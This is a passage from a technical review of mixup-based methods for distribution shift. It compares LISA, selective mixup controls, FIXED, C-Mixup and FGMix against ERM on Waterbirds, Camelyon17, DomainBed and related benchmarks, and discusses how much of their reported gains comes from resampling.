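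1. Draw a single mixing weight λ for the whole batch. The experiments used Beta(2, 2), which favours substantial blends.
2. Draw a batch of training examples.
3. Choose the same-class rule with probability p, and the same-domain rule otherwise.
4. For each example in the batch, pick a partner at random from all the training examples that satisfy the rule.
5. Blend the batch with its partners and update the model on the blends alone.

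Yao and colleagues chose p by cross-validation, which gave 0.5 on three datasets with two domains each and 1 on the other six, so they did not use the same-domain rule on those six. In their experience, the same-domain rule helps more when domain and label are strongly associated, and the same-class rule helps more when there are many domains or the association is weak. On the three datasets where they used both rules, they also tried each one alone, and the same-domain rule did slightly better than the same-class rule.

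The blending operation also varied across the nine datasets. Two used plain averaging of pixels, five used CutMix, and the two text datasets used blends of hidden features. Most of the evidence for LISA therefore concerns which examples to mix rather than linear interpolation between images.

### Familiar groups in new proportions

Four of the datasets test subpopulation shift, and Yao and colleagues scored each model on its worst combination of class and domain.

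- Coloured MNIST has handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 80% of each class has the same colour, but at test time colour is a misleading clue. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that ignores colour can reach only about 75%.
- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photos of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water.
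- CelebA has 162,770 training photos of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of them show blond men.
- CivilComments has online comments to classify as toxic or not. Its eight domains are the demographic identities that the comments mention.

The comparison included upweighting, which gives small groups more weight in training; GroupDRO, which directly optimises performance on the worst group; and in-group mixup, which blends only examples of the same class from the same domain. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

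| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Upweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| Vanilla mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Vanilla mixup with upweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| In-group mixup | 24.0 | 68.0 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| In-group mixup with upweighting | 71.6 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 69.3 |
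| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

Vanilla mixup did little to help the worst group, except on CivilComments. On Waterbirds it was 7.5 points worse than ERM. A randomly chosen partner in that dataset comes from one of the two large groups 95% of the time, so the mixed examples keep the association between bird and background.

LISA beat ERM by 25.5 points on Waterbirds and 41.5 on CelebA, but upweighting without mixing closed between 80% and 95% of the gap between ERM and LISA on each dataset. LISA's lead over mixup with upweighting is a better measure of what the pairing rules add. LISA beat the better of the two upweighted versions of mixup by 1.5 points on the digits, 2.1 on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.4 points, so the CelebA lead could be chance. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO did slightly better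 than LISA.

LISA improved accuracy for the worst group but lowered average accuracy. Its average was 91.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 97.0% for ERM, and 89.2% on CivilComments, compared with 92.2% for ERM.

In these four experiments, Yao and colleagues drew one batch per group at each step, which the algorithm above omits. If the batches are equal in size, every group has equal weight before any pairing. LISA without blending would then be ordinary balanced training, and the upweighting row in the table gives a rough estimate of how well that does. On this reading, blending well-chosen pairs adds 1.2 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CivilComments, 6.0 on CelebA and 7.3 on the digits.

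Yao and colleagues also removed the spurious correlation from three of the datasets by giving every group the same number of examples. LISA then scored 0.5 points below ERM on the digits, 1.0 below on Waterbirds and 1.1 above on CelebA, and vanilla mixup beat both on all three. The researchers concluded that LISA's gains come from cancelling spurious correlations, not from more varied data. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the blending cancels them. ERM reached 88.1% on the balanced Waterbirds data, close to LISA's 89.2% on the original, so balance alone may account for most of LISA's gain.

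### New domains, where the gains are smaller

The other five datasets have test domains that are absent from training. Camelyon17 is the lymph-node tissue task from WILDS. In FMoW, the model predicts the type of building or land use in satellite images from later years. In RxRx1, it predicts which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received in a new laboratory batch. In Amazon, it predicts the star rating of reviews by new reviewers, and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. In MetaShift, it predicts whether a photo shows a cat or a dog against a new background. The table gives the mean and standard deviation in per cent, over ten runs for Camelyon17 and three for the others.

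| Dataset | ERM | Vanilla mixup | In-group mixup | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 71.2 ± 5.3 | 75.5 ± 6.7 | 77.1 ± 6.5 |
| FMoW, worst region | 32.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 0.5 | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.7 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 26.5 ± 0.5 | 24.4 ± 0.2 | 31.9 ± 0.8 |
| Amazon, 10th percentile | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 53.8 ± 0.6 | 54.7 ± 0.0 |
| MetaShift, worst group | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 51.3 ± 0.7 | 52.7 ± 0.5 | 54.2 ± 0.7 |

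LISA has the highest average everywhere, but on Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, Yao and colleagues replaced its cross-domain rule with pairing examples of the same class regardless of domain, because that worked best. They suggest that these datasets have little spurious correlation to remove. They measured the association between domain and label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). V is 0.87 on Waterbirds but 0.11 on FMoW, 0.007 on RxRx1 and 0.0004 on Camelyon17.

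The tissue result is the most relevant one for a team with a new hospital, but it is weak evidence for mixing across hospitals. LISA beat ERM by 6.8 points, and in-group mixup, which never blends patches from two hospitals, beat ERM by 5.2. LISA's lead over ERM is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but LISA's lead over in-group mixup is only about half its standard error. Resampling cannot explain the gain, because picking partners at random from the same class leaves the shares of classes and hospitals unchanged. That leaves the ordinary benefit of augmenting data within a class.

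The benchmark also has a second unseen hospital, which supplies the validation data. LISA scored 81.8% there, about three standard errors below ERM's 84.9%. Yao and colleagues describe the test hospital as much more visually distinctive than the validation hospital. LISA may therefore trade some accuracy on slides that resemble the training data for robustness to slides that don't, but two hospitals are too few to establish this.

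The gains elsewhere are modest. On Amazon, LISA scored 54.7% on the test reviewers and vanilla mixup scored 53.3%. If the test reviewers have 75 reviews each, as the validation reviewers do, that lead is probably one more correct review, 41 instead of 40. On RxRx1, LISA gained 2.0 points on new laboratory batches but 5.3 points on the original ones, which looks more like better learning in general than robustness to a new domain. On FMoW, LISA leads ERM by 2.7 or 3.2 points, depending on which of Yao and colleagues' two figures for ERM is used.

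The MetaShift experiments also test how the benefit changes with distance. The cats in training appear on sofas and beds, and the dogs appear in one of four settings that are progressively less like the test background, a shelf. As the distance rose from 0.44 to 1.43, LISA led the best competing method by 1.2, 0.8, 1.9 and 3.3 points. At the largest distance, it classified only 37.5% of the worst group correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

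### How choosing pairs changes the training data

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, pointed out that a pairing rule also changes how often each example appears in training. Suppose three classes have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and every partner must come from a different class. The first member of each pair follows the original shares. An example of the first class leaves 0.3 and 0.1 to choose from, so its partner comes from the second class three times in four. Adding up all the cases gives the shares among partners:

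first class: 0.3 × 0.6/0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.324

second class: 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.483

third class: 0.6 × 0.1/0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.193

Averaging these with the original shares gives about 0.46, 0.39 and 0.15. The mixed labels have the same shares, because each member of a pair has a weight of one half on average. Blending therefore did not contribute to the drop in the common class's share or the rise in the rare classes' shares.

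Teney and colleagues proved that different-class pairing makes the class distribution more even unless it is already uniform. Their proof assumes that the partner is equally likely to come from any of the other classes, which gives a stronger correction, with class shares of 0.40, 0.325 and 0.275. With two classes, both versions give each class a share of exactly one half, which is the same as drawing the classes equally often, a standard remedy for label shift. Different-domain pairing evens out the domains in the same way.

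The same-class rule alone leaves each group's share of the training draws unchanged, and so does the same-domain rule. Adding a second condition changes the shares. The next table gives the shares under each rule, in per cent, calculated from the group sizes in Waterbirds using the algorithm as written, without a separate batch for each group.

| Pairing rule | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
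|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 73.0 | 3.8 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| Different class, any domain | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Same class, different domain | 38.4 | 38.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Same domain, different class | 37.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| Equal groups | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Teney and colleagues measured almost the same shares in their training runs. Both of LISA's rules entirely remove the association between bird and background, and the same-domain rule also balances the two classes. Under that rule, the 56 photos of waterbirds on land make up 37% of what the model trains on. Pairing photos of different classes regardless of domain balances the classes but leaves the association almost unchanged.

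### The same pairs without the blending

To separate the two effects, Teney and colleagues kept the selected pairs but left out the mixing. They put both members of each pair into the batch as ordinary examples, then randomly dropped half of these examples to keep the batch size the same. Any difference from ERM must then come from resampling. Earlier studies of selective mixup had not included this control.

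They ran it with every combination of class and domain rules, nine times per method, on five datasets where selective mixup had previously helped. Two are Waterbirds and CivilComments. The other three come from Wild-Time, a collection of datasets gathered over many years. Their domains are time periods, and the test data are more recent than the training data. The task in Yearbook is to classify school portraits as male or female. Another dataset has titles of scientific preprints to sort into 172 subject categories. The task in MIMIC-Readmission is to predict from hospital records whether a patient returns within 15 days. The score for these three datasets is the result in the worst test period.

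| Dataset | What resampling achieved alone | What mixing added |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Equal groups matched the best selective mixup | Nothing |
| Yearbook | Balanced classes beat ERM | Same-class mixing also beat ERM |
| Preprint titles | Selected pairs beat ERM | A further gain, similar for all rules |
| MIMIC-Readmission | Balanced classes beat ERM | A small gain |
| CivilComments | No method beat equal groups | A loss for the best pairing rule |

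Waterbirds is the clearest case where resampling explains the gain from selective mixup. Vanilla mixup was worse than ERM, and the best selective rule, which mixes examples from the same domain but different classes, was no better than sampling the four groups equally often. Teney and colleagues attribute that rule's whole gain to resampling.

Yearbook is the clearest case for mixing. Without mixing, only the pairing rules that require different classes beat ERM, as expected if their benefit came from balancing the classes. With mixing, those rules stopped being useful, and same-class mixing clearly beat ERM. Same-class pairing doesn't change the class shares, so its benefit must come from the mixing. Drawing the classes equally often and then mixing within each class gave the best result, which suggests that the benefits of class balancing and mixing add up.

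They also compared how close each rule brought the Yearbook training data to the test data. Across the test periods, rules that brought the two closer tended to have higher accuracy. The relation reversed in the first two periods, whose classes are less balanced than the training data. The resampling explanation predicts this reversal.

On the preprint titles, mixing raised accuracy by about the same amount whichever rule selected the pairs. Sampling all 172 categories equally often gave very poor accuracy, because the test distribution is much closer to the original training distribution than to a uniform one. As a check, the experiments included a model trained with the classes in their true test proportions, which would be unknown in practice. Its accuracy fell on the line that fitted the other resampling results, which is further evidence that these methods mainly correct label shift.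 Selective mixup also did worse than unmixed pairs on data from the training years and better on later years.

A similar explanation applies to the hospital records. The majority class made up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data. Combining balanced sampling with vanilla mixup brought its share to 64.3%, close to the test figure. Using the same pairs without blending them gave almost the same result.

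On CivilComments, the best rule was again same domain and different class, and it worked better without blending. Teney and colleagues still list this dataset among those where mixing is useful, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Their best rule was also the opposite of the same-class rule that Yao and colleagues chose for this dataset. LISA uses a separate batch for each group, which may explain the difference, because the pairing rule then does not have to correct the imbalance.

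### When the test data are less balanced than the training data

Resampling towards equal classes helps only if the test data are more balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues found such a shift in all three Wild-Time datasets and called it a "regression toward the mean". Worst-group accuracy has the same effect in Waterbirds and CivilComments, because it counts a rare group as much as a common one.

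Another experiment tested the opposite case by reversing Yearbook, whose original training data cover 1930 to 1970 and test data cover 1970 to 2010. In the reversed version, the models trained on the later, more balanced portraits and were tested on the earlier ones. The methods that had improved accuracy on the original dataset now reduced it, as the theory predicts.

The swap also changed hairstyles, clothes and photographic quality, so it does not isolate class balance. Teney and colleagues describe the reversal as applying to the methods that had helped before, including same-class mixing, which doesn't change the class proportions. If same-class mixing also lost accuracy, resampling can't explain that loss.

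Only about 1% of the Indiana chest X-rays described earlier showed pneumonia. Different-class pairing would train a model as if half of all patients had pneumonia, whatever their share in the training data. The model might still rank patients nearly as well, but if it outputs probabilities, it would overestimate the risk for nearly every Indiana patient.

### How much credit resampling deserves

Teney and colleagues softened their claims before publication. Their 2023 preprint credits resampling with "much" of the improvement in earlier work, while the abstract of the 2024 publication says "some". The preprint also described unmixed pairs as often doing as well as mixed ones, which the later version changed to "sometimes". The later wording fits the results on individual datasets better, since mixing clearly helped on two of the five.

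The criticism also applies less to LISA than it might seem, because Yao and colleagues controlled for the imbalance between groups by comparing LISA with upweighting and with upweighted versions of two other kinds of mixup. But they did not test the same pairs without blending, so they could not measure how much the choice of pairs contributed by itself. Their evidence therefore did not fully support their claim that the gains came from selective interpolation. Upweighting was only 1.2 points behind LISA on Waterbirds, which was already a reason to doubt that claim.

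Teney and colleagues did not run their control on coloured digits or CelebA, where LISA's lead over upweighting was largest, or on any of LISA's five domain-shift datasets. None of their datasets uses hospitals or image styles as domains. They deliberately chose datasets on which selective mixup had worked before, so the shift towards balanced classes may be less common elsewhere.

Their models were small, too. The main results for Waterbirds and CivilComments come from linear classifiers on frozen features, and the preprint titles are a 10% sample. Training the whole network on Waterbirds and CivilComments gave similar results, but they tried this with only some of the methods, and only once on CivilComments. A large network might respond differently to rare examples repeated thousands of times. It could memorise the 56 photos of waterbirds on land, and blending them with other photos would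 make this harder. This is one plausible reason for LISA's larger lead over upweighting on CelebA, but neither group tested it.

### Two designs with other aims

FIXED and C-Mixup address problems other than spurious correlation, and neither depends on resampling. FIXED, by Lu and colleagues, changes what gets mixed by blending features that DANN trains to be indistinguishable across domains. It mixes each batch's features and class labels with those of a shuffled copy, while DANN's domain classifier still receives unmixed features and real domain labels. Because the partners are random, the average shares of classes and domains stay the same, so resampling cannot explain any gain.

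The other component is a margin loss, which pushes examples away from the boundaries between classes. For an example of class y and a rival class k, it is

max{0, γ + (hₖ − h_y) / ‖∇hₖ − ∇h_y‖}

Here h is the network's score for a class and γ is the desired distance from the boundary. If the correct class's score is higher by 4 and the two gradients differ by a vector of length 2, the example is about 2 units from the boundary. With γ = 3, the loss is 1. Halving the difference in gradients would double the distance and remove the loss, so this term also encourages smoothness, but only near the training examples.

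Lu and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets (PACS, Office-Home and a set of digits) and on four datasets of human activity recorded by wearable sensors. The main result they report, a lead of 6.5 points over the best competing method, is for the sensor data. The method combines three components, so this lead does not show how much the mixing contributes. They call the version without the margin loss FIX, and they replaced DANN with CORAL to check that the mixing works with other ways of aligning domains.

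Lu and colleagues' theoretical argument is less convincing. It bounds the error on an unseen domain using a weighted mixture of the source distributions, which they interpret as mixup. As the stain example showed, pooling slides from two hospitals is not the same as averaging them, so the bound gives little support for blending features.

C-Mixup changes the partners, and its target is regression, where the label is a number instead of a class. Huaxiu Yao, the first author of the LISA paper, and colleagues proposed it in 2022. It picks partner j for example i with a probability proportional to

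exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / (2σ²))

so examples with similar labels are more likely to be mixed. Suppose the task is to estimate how much of a slide is tumour, and three slides have 10%, 20% and 80%. With σ = 10 percentage points, the slide with 20% gets a weight of 0.61 as a partner for the slide with 10%, and the slide with 80% gets practically none. The model therefore almost never trains on a blend of the 10% and 80% slides, whose mixed label could easily be wrong. A very large σ gives vanilla mixup, and a very small one leaves hardly any mixing.

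C-Mixup is roughly same-class pairing for regression. If the labels form separate clusters, nearly every partner comes from the same cluster, and each cluster keeps its share of the training draws. A control that drew the same examples without mixing them would therefore differ little from ERM.

C-Mixup ignores domains, so it mixes slides from two hospitals only if their labels overlap. If one hospital's slides contain little tumour and another's are mostly tumour, C-Mixup would almost never pair them, and the model's predictions between the two would be as unconstrained as under ERM.

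## Standardised benchmarks: mixup against plain training under equal conditions

Teams that propose a method usually run the comparison with ERM themselves. They know their own method best and tune it most carefully, often leaving the baselines at default settings. This can inflate the method's lead, as the independent re-test of DAML suggested. Standardised benchmarks are designed to remove this advantage by giving every method the same data, network and tuning budget.

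### How DomainBed compares methods

DomainBed, the test suite by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, contains seven image datasets, including PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet. DomainNet has 586,575 images in six styles and 345 classes. VLCS combines photographs of five object classes from four older collections. TerraIncognita has pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. The other two datasets contain handwritten digits, rotated by six angles in one and coloured in the other.

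The procedure hides one domain, trains on the others, tests on the hidden one, and repeats this for every domain. For each method and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, so the error bars include random variation from both tuning and training. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

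On the five datasets without digits, every method, including ERM, starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and uses random crops, flips and colour changes. This makes ERM a strong baseline. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best previously published result. The mixup version in the suite blends examples from random pairs of domains, whatever their class.

DomainBed has three rules for choosing which of the 20 trained models to keep. This choice is not supposed to use data from the hidden domain.

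1. Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of each source domain, pools these held-back images and keeps the model that does best on them. For the hospital team, this means checking on held-back patches from the three known hospitals.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains one model per source domain, each time leaving that domain out and testing on it. The settings with the best average are then used to train a final model on all the source domains.
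3. Test-domain validation keeps the model that does best on data from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods, because a real team has no such data. They include it to show how much better selection could help.

### Mixup against ERM on seven datasets

Mixup averaged 67.1%, 63.6% and 69.0% across the seven datasets under the three rules, and ERM averaged 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9%. These averages differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the gap varies by dataset. The table gives mixup's accuracy minus ERM's, in percentage points. The standard errors combine those of the two methods, treating their runs as independent.

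| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | −0.1 ± 0.1 | −3.0 ± 2.4 | −0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Rotated digits | +0.1 ± 0.0 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | −0.1 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | +0.3 ± 0.5 | +1.8 ± 1.0 | +0.9 ± 0.5 |
| PACS | −1.4 ± 0.7 | +0.4 ± 1.1 | −0.7 ± 0.4 |
| Office-Home | +1.5 ± 0.5 | +0.9 ± 0.4 | +1.4 ± 0.7 |
| TerraIncognita | +1.7 ± 0.9 | −0.1 ± 1.6 | +0.2 ± 0.4 |
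| DomainNet | −1.6 ± 0.2 | −1.4 ± 0.4 | −1.3 ± 0.3 |

Only two results hold up under all three selection rules. Mixup gains about 1 point on Office-Home (two to three standard errors) and loses about 1.5 points on DomainNet (four to seven standard errors). Most of the other differences are less than two standard errors, and with 21 comparisons a few of that size would appear by chance. On PACS and TerraIncognita, the sign of the difference depends on the selection rule.

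Mixup and ERM were fairly evenly matched across individual domains. Under training-domain validation, mixup beat ERM on nine of the 22 held-out domains in the five non-digit datasets. It won on all four Office-Home domains but lost on all four in PACS and all six in DomainNet, where the largest gaps were 3.5 points on photographs and 3.1 on clip art.

On TerraIncognita, mixup's average gain of 1.7 points comes from a single camera location, where accuracy rose from 50.8% to 60.6%. Mixup was slightly better at one of the other three locations and worse at two. If we treat the four locations as a sample of possible locations, the standard error of the gain is about 2.8 points. This is three times as large as the one in the table, which only reflects variation between runs on the same four locations.

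The coloured digits test whether a model relies on a spurious correlation. Colour predicts the label in the same direction in two of the three domains and in the opposite direction in the third. When the reversed domain was held out for testing, ERM and mixup both scored 10%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so both relied on colour. Mixing across domains cannot correct this, because both training domains contain the same misleading correlation. With test-domain validation, mixup reached only 28.8% on the reversed domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain, reached 65.2%.

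The selection rule matters more than the choice between mixup and ERM. Changing the rule moves ERM's average by up to 5.1 points, mostly because of the coloured digits. It also changes the ranking of the nine methods: mixup is second under training-domain validation and fifth under the other two rules. No method beats ERM's average by more than a point under any rule.

### A doubt about the mixing strength

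DomainBed's search range for α may be unfair to mixup. The range is listed as 10 raised to a random power between 0 and 4, so α falls between 1 and 10,000, whereas the best values on ImageNet were between 0.1 and 0.4. Half of the draws exceed 100, and at α = 100 almost every λ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the runs used this range, most of them trained on nearly even blends.

The range for α may be a misprint. It excludes mixup's default of 0.2 and is identical to the range in the row above, which is for an unrelated IRM setting. The list and the sample code in the same paper also give different ranges for another method. If the range is correct, the DomainBed scores mainly measure very strong mixing, and a team that uses α = 0.2 might see different results.

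### Nineteen methods and three kinds of shift

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) separated the kinds of shift that are mostly mixed together in DomainBed. They trained more than 85,000 models at DeepMind with 19 methods, including the cross-domain mixup from DomainBed. Four of their six datasets show simple shapes or toys under controlled conditions. The other two are Camelyon17, the lymph-node task, and iWildCam, another set of camera-trap photos of animals.

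They took two properties of each image, such as tumour status and hospital, used one as the label, and controlled how the two occurred together in training.

- **Spurious correlation.** The label and the other property go together in almost all training images. In the tissue version, three hospitals supply patches of one class only and two hospitals supply patches of the other. The researchers then add a small number of images without the correlation and vary that number.
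- **Low-data drift.** Some values of the other property are rare in training. For example, the model sees only a few patches from certain hospitals.
- **Unseen data shift.** Those values are missing from training altogether, as with a new hospital.

For the first two shifts, every combination of the two properties appears equally often in the test images. The baseline is a ResNet trained with rare combinations oversampled, so an improvement over it is less likely to come from resampling alone, which was the problem with the early results for selective mixup.

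The results vary considerably between datasets. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was learned augmentation, in which a generative network redraws an image as if it had another value of the second property. Under low-data drift, the most consistent method was pretraining on ImageNet. Under unseen data shift, pretraining and standard augmentation (random crops and colour changes) ranked highest. However, pretraining did not always help on the two real datasets, and random colour changes reduced accuracy on the tissue patches, although one might expect them to help with differences in stain.

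Wiles and colleagues plot the scores for domain mixup but discuss it only as part of a group of five domain generalisation methods, with IRM, CORAL, DANN and SagNet. They found that most of the group gave some improvement under low-data drift, and that DANN was the best of the five overall. They judge that the group offers limited gains and is rarely much better than ordinary augmentation. They do not suggest that mixup is an exception for any of the three shifts.

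Mixup had one of the smaller tuning budgets. Wiles and colleagues fixed its parameter at 0.2 and tried three learning rates, whereas they tried twelve combinations of settings for CORAL. But 0.2 had worked well elsewhere, so their test avoids the possible problem with DomainBed's search range.

Their main conclusion, that methods have improved on ERM, seems to contradict DomainBed, but much of the difference comes from how each defines ERM. They treat pretraining and augmentation as methods to compare with a network that has neither, whereas ERM in DomainBed includes both from the start. Redrawing an image in another style may also work better than averaging it with another image, because it can change a patch's stain without overlaying a second piece of tissue.

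### Several kinds of mixup side by side

*Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* compared several mixup variants on DomainBed. It also introduced FGMix, a variant that mixes the features just before the final classifier, using one example of the same class from each source domain.

FGMix computes its mixing weights from gradients instead of drawing them at random. It takes the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the classifier's parameters, and a small network scores how well each gradient agrees with the others. Examples with higher total scores get larger weights, on the assumption that an example whose gradient agrees with those from other domains contains more of what the domains share.

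The method then stretches the weights so that they can leave the range from 0 to 1. With k domains, a weight a becomes

s·a − (s − 1)/k

where s is a learned scaling factor. If the three hospitals have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and s = 3, the new weights are −0.37, 1.13 and 0.23. They still add up to one, but the blend now lies outside the triangle between the three examples. FGMix trains the scoring network and s so that the loss changes little when the classifier's parameters move slightly.

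The comparison includes Manifold Mixup, MixStyle and MetaMixup, which learns how strongly to interpolate. The figures are average accuracy in per cent, with training-domain validation.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| Mixup | 84.6 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 47.9 | 39.2 | 63.4 |
| MixStyle | 85.3 | 77.4 | 67.3 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 63.5 |
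| Manifold Mixup | 86.2 | 76.7 | 67.3 | 48.8 | 41.2 | 64.0 |
| MetaMixup | 85.2 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 47.1 | 41.8 | 64.0 |
| FGMix | 86.8 | 78.1 | 69.0 | 49.2 | 42.1 | 65.0 |
| ERM with weight averaging | 87.0 | 77.2 | 69.5 | 50.1 | 44.0 | 65.6 |
| FGMix with weight averaging | 88.4 | 78.7 | 71.3 | 52.3 | 45.1 | 67.2 |

Ordinary mixup again matches ERM on average, doing better on Office-Home and worse on DomainNet. The ERM and mixup rows come from earlier published runs on DomainBed, so they are not independent confirmation. Manifold Mixup and MetaMixup avoid the drop on DomainNet, which suggests that blending pixels at random strengths may be part of the problem there.

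FGMix leads ERM by 1.7 points, but its developers tuned it more than the methods they compared it with. They searched over four settings specific to FGMix, while they kept the mixing parameters fixed for Manifold Mixup and MixStyle. CORAL, which uses no mixing, averaged 64.6%. The 0.4-point gap between CORAL and FGMix is small next to the variation of about 1 point between FGMix's runs on most datasets.

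The FGMix ablation starts with Dirichlet mixing alone, which blends same-class features from all the source domains using random Dirichlet weights. This version scored 84.7% on PACS, slightly below ERM's 85.5%, and 47.5% on TerraIncognita, slightly above ERM's 46.1%. Both differences are within the variation between runs. FGMix's other components together added 2.1 points on PACS and 1.7 on TerraIncognita, in steps of 0.7 points or less.

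Weight averaging helped more than any of the mixup variants. It uses the average of the network's parameters over many training steps as the final model. Adding it to ERM raised the average score by 2.3 points, so ERM with weight averaging beat FGMix without it. The gains seem to combine, since FGMix with weight averaging scored 1.6 points higher than ERM with weight averaging.

Short training might explain why ordinary mixup does badly on DomainNet. With the settings in this comparison, a network sees each DomainNet image about six times and each Office-Home image about fifty times. Mixup makes memorisation harder, but a network has less chance to memorise images it sees only six times. PACS does not fit this explanation, because the network sees each image about eighty times and mixup still tends to do worse than plain training.

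### Changing the pretrained network

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, tested whether the ranking of methods depends on the pretrained network. They fine-tuned seven networks, each a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. Four were pretrained on either 1.3 million or 14 million labelled images, and three on unlabelled images. The study covers five datasets and 1,330 trained models.

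All the methods used augmentation, so the comparison shows what ordinary mixup adds to it. The first two columns of figures are averages over the seven networks, and the last shows how much the score without mixup varies between networks. All figures are in per cent.

| Dataset and score | Augmentation | Augmentation and mixup | Range over networks, without mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 82.5 | 83.9 | 76.3 to 88.5 |
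| FMoW, worst region | 36.6 | 37.0 | 34.5 to 39.1 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 91.1 | 90.6 | 85.5 to 93.9 |
| iWildCam, F1 score at new cameras | 35.4 | 36.0 | 28.4 to 40.9 |
| DomainNet, unseen style | 45.8 | 44.7 | 40.9 to 49.8 |

The F1 score combines the share of a species' animals that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species, averaged over species. Mixup changed each score by 0.4 to 1.4 points, while switching networks changed it by 4.6 to 12.5 points. A team with limited time would gain more from trying another pretrained network than from adding mixup.

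The DomainNet result independently confirms the drop in accuracy in DomainBed. Mixup reduced accuracy with six of the seven networks, by 0.4 to 2.6 points, with standard deviations of no more than 0.5. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points with the seventh, a transformer pretrained on 14 million labelled images.

The Camelyon17 results are harder to interpret. Mixup helped four of the networks, by 0.7 to 2.7 points, and hurt the other three. For those three, the mixup and CORAL columns list identical scores and standard deviations, including an unusual 78.9% with a standard deviation of 11.6. One column probably contains a copying error, and if it is the mixup column, the average loss of 0.5 points is not real.

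In a separate experiment on Camelyon17 with the benchmark's default network, a DenseNet-121, ERM reached 70.8%, augmentation raised this to 82.0%, and adding mixup raised it to 91.8%. Mixup also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 to 0.7 points. This is the best result for mixup on the tissue task, and the gain is about three standard errors. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, however, vanilla mixup beat ERM on the same task by less than a point. The benefit evidently depends on the rest of the training setup, and with a better pretrained network, augmentation alone reached almost 94%.

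On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues gave every method batches with equal numbers from each group, so mixup's 1.4-point gain is on top of resampling. This agrees with the finding that balancing the groups accounts for most of the improvement on this dataset. GroupMix, a version of mixup that gives small groups more weight, reached 86.3%, while GroupDRO, which does no mixing, reached 88.0%.

### Scores in 2025

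ERM has improved a great deal on these benchmarks since 2020. *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports the following average accuracies (%) on the same five DomainBed datasets.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| CORAL | 67.3 | not tested |
| Predictions of 18 models, averaged | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Parameters of 18 models, averaged | 69.0 | 67.1 |
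| High-rate Mixout | 69.1 | 66.3 |

In 2020, ERM averaged 63.8% in DomainBed with the same type of network. Its score has since risen by 4 points, more than twice FGMix's lead over ERM, so an old mixup score cannot be fairly compared with a new ERM score. CORAL, one of the strongest methods in 2020, is now slightly behind ERM.

At each training step, Mixout randomly replaces 80% of the ResNet's parameters, or 90% of the transformer's, with their values from before fine-tuning, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state. Despite its name, it is not a form of mixup, because it doesn't blend images, features or labels. Training with Mixout took about a quarter less computation than ERM, whereas the two averaging methods needed 18 separate training runs.

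Mixout beat ERM by 1.35 points with ResNet-50, but about 85% of that gain came from TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 58.4%. Mixout was slightly worse than ERM on VLCS and DomainNet.

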